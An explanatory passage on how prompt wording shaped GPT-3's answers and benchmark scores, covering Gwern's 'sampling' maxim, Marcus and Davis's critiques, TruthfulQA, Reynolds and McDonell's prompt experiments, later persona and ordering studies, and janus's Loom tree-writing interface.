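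4. A wrong answer may therefore be a good prediction of a writer who would get the question wrong, even though the same model would give the right answer after a different prompt.

So one wrong answer doesn't show that GPT-3 lacks the knowledge. Gwern wrote on Twitter that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." *The GPT-3 in Your MFA* (2020), a discussion on the web forum MetaFilter, quotes this maxim in a comment of 18 July. Gwern added that in the overwhelming majority of cases where GPT-3 had failed him, he eventually found a prompt and settings that worked. The maxim echoes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show that a program has bugs but never that it has none. Gwern also compared careless testers to a psychologist who gives an intelligence test to a sulking child, since it is hard to do well on such a test by accident and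 easy to fail it on purpose. The essay "Simulators" later compared the mistake to blaming the laws of physics when somebody fails a test.

A small calculation shows how much difference the prompt can make. Suppose that, after some question, GPT-3's prediction is a mixture of two kinds of writer. One is an expert, with a probability of 0.2, who gives the right answer nine times in ten. The other is careless, with a probability of 0.8, and gives the right answer three times in ten. The right answer then has a probability of

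0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42

Now add a cue to the prompt, perhaps a heading that sounds like a textbook, which appears before half of expert texts and before one in twenty careless ones. By Bayes' rule the probability that the writer is an expert becomes

(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.10 / 0.14 ≈ 0.71

and the right answer now has a probability of 0.71 × 0.9 + 0.29 × 0.3, or about 0.73. Nothing in the model has changed. A cue can also do harm. If spelling mistakes are ten times likelier in careless texts, a badly spelled question has the opposite effect:

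| Prompt | Probability that the writer is an expert | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Cue typical of experts | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Cue typical of careless writers | 0.02 | 0.31 |

A temperature of zero exaggerates the difference. If there are only two possible answers, a model that gives the right one a probability of 0.42 is always wrong at that setting, and one that gives it 0.73 is always right. A tester who saw only the outputs would think the model had gone from being unable to do the task to mastering it.

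The example also shows the limits of prompting. No cue can raise the probability of a right answer above 0.9, because even the best writer the model can imitate is wrong one time in ten. If the model's version of an expert were right only three times in ten, a cue for expertise would change only the style of the answer. GPT-3 does not contain two labelled writers, and a real prompt carries many cues at once.

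In the post *GPT-3*, Sabeti tested how prompts affect the quality of the model's fiction. He kept the title and author of an imaginary story the same and varied the line above them, from "Here is an award winning short story:" to "I wrote this short story plz enjoy:". He ran each version five times and left out the outputs that were not stories. The stories got worse in the order he expected, although he judged them himself and knew which prompt had produced each one.

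Users applied the same idea to questions. In one anecdote from the period, someone asked for a "supersmart" version of the AI, hoping for a better answer. By the reasoning above this might work, since the word makes a careless writer less likely. But one anecdote isn't enough to tell whether the word helped or a second attempt would have been right anyway. The LessWrong user who asked AI Dungeon's mathematicians about parentheses got little from a similar request. Other researchers later measured how much rewording raised GPT-3's scores.

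### How far the excuse stretches

Taken strictly, Gwern's maxim could excuse any model's failure on any test, because someone can always say that a better prompt exists. Gwern answered this objection when he produced the better prompt, as Cammarata did for nonsense questions. Without a working prompt, the claim that one exists is not evidence of what the model can do.

Repeated failure is also evidence that GPT-3 lacks an ability, though never proof. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that GPT-3 has an ability, and that if it does, any sensible prompt would bring it out three times in ten. After ten different prompts have failed, that chance drops to about 3 per cent. This assumes that the prompts are really different, and ten rewordings with the same defect would count for much less. Gwern himself reasoned this way about puns. He also reported that when he gave GPT-3 more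 and more examples of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or even number of ones, its probabilities stayed at almost exactly 50:50.

A success may prove less than the maxim allows, because the prompt may have supplied part of the answer. The debate began again in 2022, when the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter published new nonsense questions that GPT-3 had answered as if they were serious. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post by a user called rictic, reused the "yo be real" prompt and got much better results. A commenter objected that the prompt made the task far easier by including a warning that some of the questions would be nonsense. He guessed that the model might assign a probability of 1 in 10,000 to an ordinary question being nonsense, and about 1 in 3 with the warning.

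A reader who expects 1 question in 10,000 to be nonsense needs evidence about 40,000 times likelier to appear in a nonsense question than in a sensible one to be 80 per cent sure that a question is nonsense. A reader who expects 1 in 3 needs evidence only eight times likelier, and a strange combination of words might be enough. An understanding of bridges or countries would supply the stronger evidence, so catching nonsense unprompted is better evidence of a model's understanding than catching it after a warning.

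Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, tested whether GPT-3 might be separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, whether or not the unusual ones meant anything (Davis 2022). His prompt let it answer, reply "I don't know", or reply "yo be real", and gave an example of each. It replied "yo be real" when he asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, a strange but meaningful question whose answer is almost certainly yes. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Based on every question he had tried, Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable. His sample was small, and someone else might find a better prompt for these questions too, but his result fits Sabeti's trouble with Hawaii, in that the model had learned something about nonsense but much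 less than a person knows.

### Marcus and Davis: the failures are real

Davis had been a critic from the beginning. In August 2020, he and the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, published in MIT Technology Review, that the model had little grasp of the world its sentences describe. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In the best-known prompt, written in the second person, you pour a glass of cranberry juice, absentmindedly add a teaspoon of grape juice, cannot smell anything because of a cold, and drink it. GPT-3 continued: "You are now dead." In response to another prompt, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit decide to wear a bathing suit to court.

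A defender can say that GPT-3 was completing a story, and that stories don't usually mention an absentminded mistake and a blocked nose unless something is about to go wrong. This is plausible, because in one run the model went on to add a moral, advising the reader to know what is in a drink before drinking it. However, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* also includes versions of the story with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At a temperature of zero, the drinker went to the hospital in each of these versions but died in the one with grape juice. The conventions of a story explain why something bad happened, but not why grape juice was worse than bleach.

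Marcus and Davis expected someone to get the right answer from GPT-3 with a better prompt, so they tried one themselves. They presented the story as one of several questions about dangerous and safe mixtures, with two answers to choose from, and GPT-3 correctly chose the safe one. They argued that nobody can know in advance which wording will work. A person who already knows that grape juice is harmless can keep rewording the question until the model answers correctly, but a person who needs to find out can't tell a good prompt from a bad one. One correct choice between two options is also weak evidence, since a guess would be right half the time.

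Summers-Stay compared GPT-3 to an improv actor who never breaks character and fakes whatever he doesn't know, which is close to what Cammarata had written in its defence. Critics and defenders largely agreed on what the model was doing, but drew different conclusions because they were asking different questions. Gwern wanted to know whether the model had the knowledge at all, which a single good prompt can be enough to show. Marcus and Davis wanted to know whether people could rely on its answers, which depends on its average performance over ordinary prompts, and they were clearly right that in 2020 people could not. Their further claim, that GPT-3 had learned only correlations between words and never inferred anything about the world, was much stronger than a collection of failures could support, for the reason Gwern gave.

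They counted 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 tests, but called these figures "essentially meaningless". They had designed the questions to be hard, tried them first in AI Dungeon and thrown out those it handled well. Gwern complained in the comments on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* that critics were even more eager to share bad samples than enthusiasts were to share good ones. He was annoyed that so many articles cited Lacker's post as proof that GPT-3 was stupid.

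### TruthfulQA: when better prediction gives worse answers

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans replaced anecdotes with a systematic test, TruthfulQA. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because they hold a false belief, in 38 categories including health, law and politics. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", and a common wrong answer is that you get arthritis.

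People answered 94 per cent of the questions truthfully. The best model, the largest GPT-3, reached 58 per cent, and only with a helpful prompt. That prompt, a more careful version of asking for a supersmart AI, contained instructions to take each question literally, avoid common myths, and answer "I have no comment" unless certain.

Larger models generally did worse. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, was 17 per cent less truthful than a similar model with 125 million. When the researchers changed a few words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, the larger models did better. The argument from prediction implies this pattern. A small model often produces something vague or irrelevant, which the benchmark does not count as false. A larger one has learned what people usually write after a question about cracking knuckles, so it repeats the myth.

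TruthfulQA supports both sides. Some of GPT-3's errors came from accurately predicting what people write, and further training in prediction would not remove them. But they were still failures for anyone who wanted the truth, and the best prompt the researchers tried did not eliminate them. Lin and her colleagues had tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right, much as Marcus and Davis had done with AI Dungeon, so the 58 per cent does not measure GPT-3's everyday accuracy.

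### Which failures remain

Later models no longer make the simplest mistakes of 2020. A commenter on *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense* reports that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released at the end of 2022, handled a list of questions that GPT-3 had answered badly, with no instruction to "be real". The assistants of 2025 and 2026 can also check short strings of parentheses and correctly say that grape juice is safe to drink. The improvement comes partly from greater ability and partly from training such as RLHF, which gives the model a default character who tries to answer correctly, so the user no longer has to write that character into the prompt.

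Answering without knowing has lasted longer. In *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI compared two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22 per cent correctly and 26 per cent wrongly, and declined 52 per cent. OpenAI blamed tests that score only accuracy, because a guess may earn a point on them and "I don't know" never does.

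## Prompt experiments: what changing the wording did to GPT-3's scores

Cammarata and Sabeti changed GPT-3's answers by adding a few lines to the prompt, and they judged the effect by reading a few dozen answers. Other early users turned such tricks into general methods, and from 2021 some of them ran GPT-3 on standard tests to measure how much a change of wording affected its scores.

### Gwern's method

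Gwern began using the API in June 2020 and published his samples online in a long collection of poems, parodies and dialogues, with advice on how to get similar ones. He called the technique prompt programming because the prompt did the job that code does in ordinary software. His basic method was to imagine that a person had already written what he wanted, work out how that document would begin, and write that opening. To get a simple summary, one prompt has its speaker mention that a second grader (a child of seven or eight) asked what a passage means, instead of requesting a summary, because a plain explanation would naturally follow.

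He suggested testing a prompt by imagining that it had arrived by email from a stranger. If the reader could take it for a joke or spam, GPT-3 could treat it as one. He also advised leaving out irrelevant details, since writers seldom mention things that don't matter. People usually make the same argument to defend the completion in which GPT-3 had someone die after drinking grape juice.

Naming a writer in the prompt quickly gave GPT-3 a lot of context. Gwern Branwen had thought he would need to fine-tune GPT-3 on his essays before it could imitate him, but a line announcing a new essay by him and naming his website was enough.

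Sometimes he had to write the first words of the output himself. When he asked for literary parodies, GPT-3 would start one and then switch to one-line reviews of famous novels, or to fan fiction with a self-indulgent preface. When he wrote the first two or three sentences of a parody, the model finished it and produced dozens more.

Gwern put most of GPT-3's remaining errors down to four causes:

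- The context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, was too short.
- The prompt didn't make clear what kind of text should follow.
- Random sampling picked an unlikely token and spoiled an answer the model would usually have got right.
- The division of text into tokens hid the letters and digits that the model needed.

The last of these causes was tokenization. GPT-3's tokens split long numbers unpredictably, so the same digits could be tokenized differently in different sums. Commas break a number into groups of at most three digits, and another user, Matt Brockman, found in thousands of trials that adding them made GPT-3's arithmetic several times more accurate. Putting spaces between letters helped with anagrams for the same reason. Gwern considered that GPT-3 might lack the ability only after ruling out all four causes.

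Most of this came from one person's experience, but benchmark results were consistent with it. The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 scored worse than chance on this test in OpenAI's paper. Better prompts raised its score above 70 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for the best specialized systems.

### A translation test

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reported that GPT-3 scored higher when its prompt contained more solved examples. With no examples, it often scored less than half as high as it did with many. The usual explanation, called meta-learning, was that GPT-3 learned each task from the examples in its prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021), Reynolds and McDonell argued that the model can already do the task and the examples mostly indicate which task is wanted.

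To test this they had GPT-3 translate French sentences into English. The sentences came from a 2014 translation competition, and the score was BLEU, which compares a program's translations with a person's:

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words in the program's output that also occur in the human translation, *p*₂ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four words. *B* lowers the score if the output is too short. A perfect match scores 100, but good translations score far lower because two competent translators rarely choose the same words.

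Reynolds and McDonell used two of the smaller GPT-3 models, Babbage and Curie, and compared them with the models of 6.7 and 13 billion parameters in OpenAI's paper. OpenAI had not disclosed the sizes of the models it sold, so this matching was a guess, and outside estimates later put both well below those sizes. They tried prompts in three styles:

- **OpenAI's format**, which they copied from the 2020 paper.
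- **Simple colon**, which has one line with "French:" and the sentence, and a second line with "English:" and nothing after it.
- **Master translator**, a scrap of narrative that presents a French phrase and continues: "The masterful French translator flawlessly translates the phrase into English:"

| Prompt | Model | No examples | 1 example | 10 examples | 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
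| OpenAI's format, as published | 6.7 billion | 15.5 | 31.6 | – | 36.4 |
| OpenAI's format, as published | 13 billion | 22.4 | 31.4 | – | 38.3 |
| OpenAI's format, repeated | Babbage | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.1 | – |
| OpenAI's format, repeated | Curie | 18.7 | 24.1 | 27.9 | – |
| Simple colon | Babbage | 23.5 | 18.0 | 24.1 | – |
| Simple colon | Curie | 33.3 | 27.6 | 33.4 | – |
| Master translator | Babbage | 26.5 | – | – | – |
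| Master translator | Curie | 32.9 | – | – | – |

On Curie, a prompt format with two labels, each followed by a colon, raised the 0-shot score from 18.7 to 33.3. That was higher than the score for OpenAI's format with ten examples. Adding ten examples to the colon prompt raised its score by only 0.1. The result surprised Gwern.

The other comparisons are less favorable to 0-shot prompts. On Babbage, the colon prompt with no examples scored 23.5, below the 25.1 that OpenAI's format reached with ten. No prompt came near OpenAI's published 64-shot scores, which Reynolds and McDonell could not try to reproduce because the API did not accept prompts that long. Their attempts to repeat OpenAI's 1-shot results came out seven to ten points too low, so the models they used were probably not the ones in OpenAI's paper. They tested only one task, for lack of money and time, and did not report results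 for the largest GPT-3. The experiment shows that OpenAI's 0-shot score greatly understated what the model could do, but not that examples are useless, even for translation.

### Locating a task or learning it

Translation supports what Reynolds and McDonell called task location, the idea that examples in a prompt help the model find a task it has already learned. Ten pairs of English and French sentences contain perhaps two hundred French words, and most of the words in the next sentence won't be among them, so the model must already have the vocabulary and grammar in its parameters. The examples can only indicate that translation is wanted, in which direction and in what layout, and a short prompt without examples can do the same.

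The single example in the colon format gives the idea some support, because it cut Curie's score from 33.3 to 27.6. The researchers read the output and found that GPT-3 was treating the example as the start of a continuous text and carrying its content into the translation of the next sentence. It was less likely to treat ten unrelated examples this way.

Reynolds and McDonell also noticed that OpenAI's 0-shot prompt often failed completely. GPT-3 would write another French sentence, or a row of underscores like a blank to fill in. BLEU does not distinguish a bad translation from no translation. Suppose Curie translated equally well with either 0-shot prompt whenever it translated at all, and its failures were of normal length but matched nothing. Each *p* in the formula, and therefore the score, would then shrink in proportion to the share of sentences it attempted. Since 18.7 is 56 per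 cent of 33.3, failing to attempt 44 per cent of the sentences would account for the whole gap. Reynolds and McDonell suspected something similar and predicted that removing such failures would bring 0-shot and 64-shot scores closer together. They did not check, but they recommended that benchmarks report scores both with and without the failures.

Gwern, by contrast, thought GPT-3 did learn from its prompt, although its parameters stay fixed, because the numbers it computes while reading act as a temporary model made for that text. Invented tasks fit his view better than translation does. One of the 2021 authors later gave the example of a language called Roish, which is English with "ro" added to the end of every word. GPT-3 cannot have read any Roish, so it has to get the rule from the prompt. A defender of task location can answer that the model already knew how to add an ending to words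 and needed the example only to find out which ending. The two accounts are then hard to tell apart, since in both the model combines a general skill with a detail it has just read.

The same author later complained that readers had taken the paper to mean that 0-shot prompts are always better, and recommended including examples in the prompt when the format is unusual or the task is easier to show than to describe.

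### Characters, steps and metaprompts

If a prompt mainly locates something the model already knows, naming a person can work as well as naming a task. Reynolds and McDonell called this using a proxy. A user could ask GPT-3 how Mahatma Gandhi or Ayn Rand would answer a moral question instead of spelling out the principles the answer should follow. To get careful explanations and honest corrections, the user could set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reynolds and McDonell thought this more reliable than ordering the model to point out every mistake, because GPT-3 might continue the order as a comic sketch in which one speaker is always wrong and the other grows increasingly exasperated.

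They explained this by pointing out that GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways anyone might continue a prompt, not just one person's way. After the instruction "Translate French to English:" and a French sentence, the next sentence could be the translation, or it could be more French, because people also translate whole paragraphs. Starting a new line after the French makes a translation more likely, and so does asking for a translation of "this French sentence". The label "English:" leaves hardly any other continuation. They thought a good prompt should rule out the continuations the user doesn't want.

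GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if the first token has to be the answer to a hard question, the model can't work through the problem first. If it writes down intermediate results, it can use them to reach the answer. Users had already led GPT-3 through arithmetic this way, one step at a time. Reynolds and McDonell proposed doing it with a metaprompt, a general phrase that leads the model to write its own instructions for the problem, such as "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." They warned against letting the model state an answer early, because it would then write a justification for that answer. To get a final answer, their program tracked how likely GPT-3 was to write "Thus, the correct answer is" at each point, and inserted the phrase where that probability peaked.

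GPT-3 got one of their examples wrong. When asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x*x, and told to split the problem into steps, it multiplied three threes together and got 27. The answer is 81, since f(3) is 9 and f(9) is 81. One of the authors later admitted that they had first thought 27 was right, and said nobody had pointed out the error for months.

Another metaprompt was a story about a machine called the Expert Generator, which finds the person best qualified to answer a question, and GPT-3 filled in the name. Asked why the sky is blue, it named Carl Sagan, who gave a correct explanation about the scattering of light. Asked how to make advanced AI safe, it named Elon Musk. For f(f(3)), it named the mathematician John von Neumann, who stared silently at the narrator every time he repeated the question, which was a reasonable way to continue the story.

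*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, a 2022 paper by Takeshi Kojima and colleagues, measured how much the step-by-step wording helped, which Reynolds and McDonell had not done. It tested a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. On a set of arithmetic word problems, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the model's accuracy from 17.7 to 78.7 per cent. Reynolds and McDonell's 2021 sentence about splitting the problem into steps raised it to 72.2 per cent.

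### Sorting, order and capital letters

A footnote to the 2022 essay "Simulators" collects other cases in which the prompt alone changed GPT-3's score. In the most striking one, a 0-shot prompt that looked like Python code raised its accuracy at sorting lists by 400 per cent. One possible explanation is that GPT-3 predicts text, and programming manuals almost always show the correct output of a sorting command. Adding examples after a description of the task lowered accuracy, and more examples lowered it further. The explanation offered at the time was that GPT-3 followed the description well but was poor at working out the rule from examples, and that the examples led it to rely on the weaker method.

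Later tests mostly did not support the result for code. Someone repeated the test with davinci-002, a newer base model from OpenAI, on 200 lists of ten items. With 32 examples the model sorted about 25 per cent of the lists correctly. With no examples it sorted about 60 per cent, whether the prompt was plain or in Python. On Mixtral, a base model from the French company Mistral, none of the prompts made a difference larger than chance. Researchers who compared code with ordinary text on a wider range of tasks and three OpenAI models also found that, with few exceptions, code was not consistently better. The fivefold gain may have been real for the 2020 model, but it did not apply to language models in general.

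*SortBench* (2025), a benchmark of list sorting, gives every model the same plain 0-shot prompt, on the grounds that such a basic ability shouldn't depend on clever wording. The prompt still mentions Python, to specify which order counts as sorted.

The footnote also reports gains of up to 30 per cent from changing the order of the examples in a few-shot prompt. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Tony Zhao and colleagues found that order alone could change GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points. GPT-3 favored answers that appeared often in the examples or near the end of them. If a prompt shows four film reviews and the last two are negative, the model is more likely to call the fifth one negative. This is hard to explain with a simple version of task location, because the same four reviews identify the same task in any order. It fits better with the observation that GPT-3 reads the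 examples as a sequence and continues whatever pattern it finds, including accidental ones. *Optimizing Example Ordering for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that order still affected the results of several newer models, and proposed using a model's own probabilities to pick a good order.

The last item on the list is a gain of 30 per cent from capitalizing the correct answers, which the essay reports without further detail. The likely reason is that a benchmark may score a model by the probability it gives to each permitted answer, and "positive" and "Positive" are different tokens. A model that gives capitalized words a higher probability after a colon can score worse on lower-case answers, even if it can tell that a film review is positive. Its score would then rise when the capital letter came back, without the model having learned anything more about films.

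### Misleading prompts and lucky ones

Gwern advised treating GPT-3 as a reader who has to understand the prompt. Albert Webson and Ellie Pavlick tested a version of this assumption in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (2021). They wrote more than 30 prompts for judging whether one sentence follows from another, some with sensible instructions, some with irrelevant ones, and some with instructions for a different task. After training on a few examples, the models did about as well with many of the irrelevant or misleading prompts as with the good ones. The largest GPT-3 showed the same pattern.

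This doesn't refute Reynolds and McDonell, because models that receive examples can identify the task from them and ignore the surrounding words. But models trained to follow instructions often did well with bad prompts even without examples, which is stronger evidence against the view that prompts work through their meaning. A prompt may therefore work for reasons unrelated to what its author meant. For example, the master translator prompt scored three points higher than the simple colon prompt on Babbage and 0.4 lower on Curie, but the researchers did not test it without "masterful" and "flawlessly". The scores could come entirely from the layout, which makes anything but an English sentence an unlikely continuation.

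EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that trained open models similar to GPT-3, ran many prompts on SST, a test of telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The GPT-3 model Curie averaged 67.4 per cent, with a standard deviation of about eight points between prompts, so a tester could easily get anything from 59 to 75 per cent depending on the wording. The prompts that worked best on one model were no more likely than others to work well on another. EleutherAI had expected some overlap. The lack of it was another reason to doubt that good prompts worked mainly by resembling the kind of document in which people answer correctly, since the same prompts should then have tended to work well on models trained on similar text.

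The lack of agreement also suggests that some winning prompts were just lucky. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 200 questions, and every prompt has a true score of 60 per cent. Chance typically moves each result by about 3.5 points, so the best of the 20 will on average score about 66 per cent. Publishing that score would report a six-point gain where there was none. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another, as careful studies now do. Reynolds and McDonell describe no separate set for choosing prompts. Luck of this kind could explain the small differences between their better prompts, but not their jump from 18.7 to 33.3.

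The problem also affects comparisons between models. If each model has its own best wording, a single prompt can favor one by accident, and searching separately for each model's best prompt favors the model that gets the most thorough search. By Gwern's maxim about sampling, a low score doesn't rule out that the model could have done better.

### Does an expert persona help?

By 2025, chatbot users were routinely advised to start prompts with phrases like "you are an expert in physics". Savir Basil, Ethan Mollick and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School tested this in *Playing Pretend* (2025). They gave six models difficult multiple-choice questions in science, engineering and law, with different personas in the prompt. Expert personas generally did not improve accuracy, even when the expertise matched the subject. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception. Personas with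 little knowledge, such as a layperson or a toddler, generally lowered accuracy.

This is consistent with the 2021 advice that naming an expert helps a model to answer like one. That advice was for base models, which have to infer from the prompt who is writing, whereas the models in the Wharton test had been trained further to be helpful and correct. The calculation with two kinds of writer started with a probability of 0.2 that the writer was an expert, so a good cue could help a lot. Suppose further training has already raised that probability to 0.95. The right answer then has a probability of 0.87, and a cue ten times more likely to appear with an expert than with a careless writer raises it only to 0.90. A cue ten times more likely to appear with a careless writer lowers it to 0.69. Expert personas should then do almost nothing and ignorant ones should lower accuracy, which is roughly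 what the Wharton team found.

But a simpler explanation for the toddler result is that an assistant trained to follow instructions answers badly because the user has in effect asked it to. The experiment can't distinguish this from the idea that the prompt selects a kind of writer. A better test would ask a base model the same questions with and without an expert's name, keeping the layout identical. The 2021 master translator experiment lacked this control.

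## Loom: an interface for writing many continuations at once

Loom was a writing program for GPT-3 that a handful of people were testing by February 2021. It kept every continuation, whereas AI Dungeon discarded a continuation once the player asked for another one. A Loom user could ask for five continuations of the same passage, compare them, continue any of them, and return to the others later.

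The people behind Loom used several names. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), which came out in the same month as their paper on prompts, described the interface without naming it. Loom's code is on GitHub under the account socketteer. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* credits Loom to janus, who had asked to appear under a pseudonym and worked at Conjecture, an alignment start-up.

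According to a former housemate, janus had studied optics as an amateur, making interference patterns and working out the mathematics, until an old school friend introduced them to GPT-3 in the summer of 2020. They began with AI Dungeon, later got access to the API, and spent hundreds of hours with the model. The preface to *Simulacra and Simulation*, a collection of janus's posts, says their two most important ideas are probably that base models are simulators and that language models are multiverse generators. Janus introduced Loom in a blog post named after the second idea. The post's analogy apparently helped inspire the tool, according to *Link to "Language models are multiverse generators"*, a LessWrong post recommending the blog post.

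### A prompt as the root of a tree

A prompt leaves most of a situation open. "A stranger knocked at the door of the inn after midnight" doesn't specify who the stranger is, which century it is, or whether anyone will open the door. Each sampled sentence specifies a little more. If one continuation mentions a tired horse, the rest of it probably won't include cars, while another continuation of the same prompt may have a taxi in the yard.

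Reynolds and McDonell distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. Interpretational multiplicity concerns the present, such as whether a hero's mentor is good or evil. Dynamic multiplicity concerns what happens next from the same present, such as whether the hero finds a way out. A single sentence can reduce both. Suppose a prompt makes a good and an evil mentor equally likely, and the model then writes that the mentor quietly locked the door behind the hero. If that sentence is three times as common in stories with evil mentors as in stories with good ones, the chance that this mentor is evil rises from 50 to 75 per cent, and later sentences will reflect that. It was similarly uncertain whether John understood parentheses until his first few answers made him a pupil who didn't.

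A program can build a tree of possible continuations by sampling several from the same prompt, keeping them all, and continuing each one. The whole tree is far too large to generate. GPT-3's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 2.5 billion possible two-token continuations, though almost all have negligible probability.

Branching after every fixed number of tokens wastes effort, because sometimes only one continuation makes sense. Reynolds and McDonell noted that the model often gives its top token a probability above 99 per cent, and that branching there produces nonsense. They therefore proposed adaptive branching, in which the program samples different tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 90 per cent, a token with a probability of 99 per cent will almost always be the only branch. If the candidates have probabilities of 50,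 30, 15 and 5 per cent, the program makes three or four branches. The resulting tree has long unbranched stretches where the text is predictable and forks where it could go several ways.

They thought readers and writers already do something similar, since a thriller reader keeps several versions of the mentor in mind and adjusts them with each chapter.

### Where the quantum analogy fails

Reynolds and McDonell compared this tree with the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in the 1950s. In this interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe, and the observer branches too. Reynolds and McDonell also borrowed an idea from the physicist David Deutsch, who imagined a universal virtual reality generator able to simulate every physically possible environment. They described language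 models as a first approximation of this generator that still fell well short of it.

The analogy describes the shape of the tree well, but the probabilities work differently. In quantum mechanics, each path to an outcome has an amplitude, a number that can be negative, and physicists add the amplitudes before squaring the total to get a probability. Two paths with amplitudes of 0.5 and −0.5 would each give a probability of 0.25 alone, but together they cancel and the outcome never happens. This is interference, the effect janus had studied in light. Paths don't cancel in a language model, so if a story can reach the hero's death by two routes with a probability of 0.25 each, the hero dies half the time. Once quantum branches have separated and interference is negligible, their probabilities also add in the ordinary way, but then the analogy fits a series of coin tosses just as well.

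Branches that nobody samples also don't exist as text, whereas Everett's branches are all equally real. And Loom's users can do what an observer in Everett's universe can't, which is to go back, read the other branches and copy a good sentence from one to another. A reader of *Language Ex Machina*, an essay that janus later made with Loom, was frustrated when the text began mixing up quantum and classical uncertainty. (The 2022 essay "Simulators" also turned to physics, to compare the model with a law of nature.)

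### Would a chess engine count?

One reader of the multiverse post found its way of thinking natural and got useful ideas from it, but suspected that it seemed profound mainly because people read meaning into text. Stockfish, a chess engine, also faces many options at every move and scores each one. A programmer could convert the scores *s* into probabilities with the formula

*p*ᵢ = e^(*s*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/*T*)

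and draw moves at random, which would produce a branching tree of games. By this reasoning Stockfish is a multiverse generator too, as is a program that calculates poker strategies.

The objection is right about the tree, but the two sets of probabilities mean different things. For three chess moves that score 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula gives probabilities of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 at *T* = 1, and 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at *T* = 0.25. Nothing about chess makes either setting correct, because the scores measure how good a move is, not how often anyone plays it. A language model has a natural setting, *T* = 1, where its probabilities are its predictions of what people write.

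However, a chess program trained to predict human players' moves would also produce a tree of plausible games in realistic proportions. GPT-3 would still differ in how much its starting point leaves open. A chess position includes everything the rules depend on. In poker, the opponent's cards are hidden, but a player who has seen only their own two cards can list all 1,225 hands the opponent might hold. Nobody can list everything that the sentence about the stranger at the inn leaves out. So "multiverse generator" describes a great many programs, and GPT-3 is unusual among them for how open its starting points are.

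### How Loom works

The feature list that socketteer, in *loom*, published with the code calls the program an experimental, tree-based writing interface for GPT-3. A session goes roughly like this:

1. **Write an opening.** It becomes the root node of the tree.
2. **Generate children.** The user sets how many continuations to request and presses a key. Loom attaches each one to the current node as a separate child.
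3. **Choose a child and repeat.** The next prompt consists of the chosen node and the text of the nodes above it, as far as the model's context window allows.
4. **Switch views.** The tree view shows the nodes as a branching diagram, and the user can hide branches or "hoist" a node so that it temporarily acts as the root. Read mode shows a single path, from the root to the current node, as continuous text.
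5. **Split and merge.** If a continuation starts well and ends badly, the user can split it in the middle and generate new endings from the split. Merging joins a node to its parent or its children.

Loom can also show the model's alternative tokens at a given point and swap one in. A separate view, the block multiverse, plots the probabilities of many possible continuations a few tokens long. To draw the plot, the user clicks "Wavefunction", types a prompt, and clicks "Propagate". Clicking on a block enlarges it and rescales the probabilities inside it. If "the" has a probability of 0.2 and "the door" has 0.06, clicking on "the" shows "door" with a probability of 0.06 / 0.2 = 0.3. Clicking "Propagate" again extends the plot from there.

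Loom and its successors now serve mostly people who explore base models: a version for the note-taking program Obsidian had 5,970 downloads by May 2026, according to Obsidian Stats, and *First Cloth* (2026) records the first session with another successor, coloom. In that session a person typed "The two of them sat at the loom, human and machine," and requested two continuations from gpt-4-base, a base model from OpenAI. The program recorded natural logarithms of the model's probabilities for the next word, which convert as follows:

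| Next word | Logarithm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% |
| and | −2.39 | 9.2% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% |
| as | −3.78 | 2.3% |

One continuation began with "working", the most likely next word, and became a romance between the human and the machine. The other began with "as", which was not among the five most likely words, and was about a boy whose loom grows into a computer while an old woman becomes more and more alone. The top five words had a combined probability of only 36 per cent, so most continuations would have started with a different word. A user who had seen only the romance might have concluded that the model had romantic ideas about machines.

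### What the first testers found

Reynolds and McDonell wrote that the idea for the tree came from people who were using GPT-3 as an ordinary writing assistant, one continuation at a time, and wanted more of its ideas and better ways to organize them. Five people tested the interface and wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with it. Three reported a sense of creative freedom they had not imagined before. This is weak evidence, because the group was small and the researchers reported no comparison with an ordinary text editor. The researchers also judged the stories themselves when they wrote that they showed "astonishing ingenuity."

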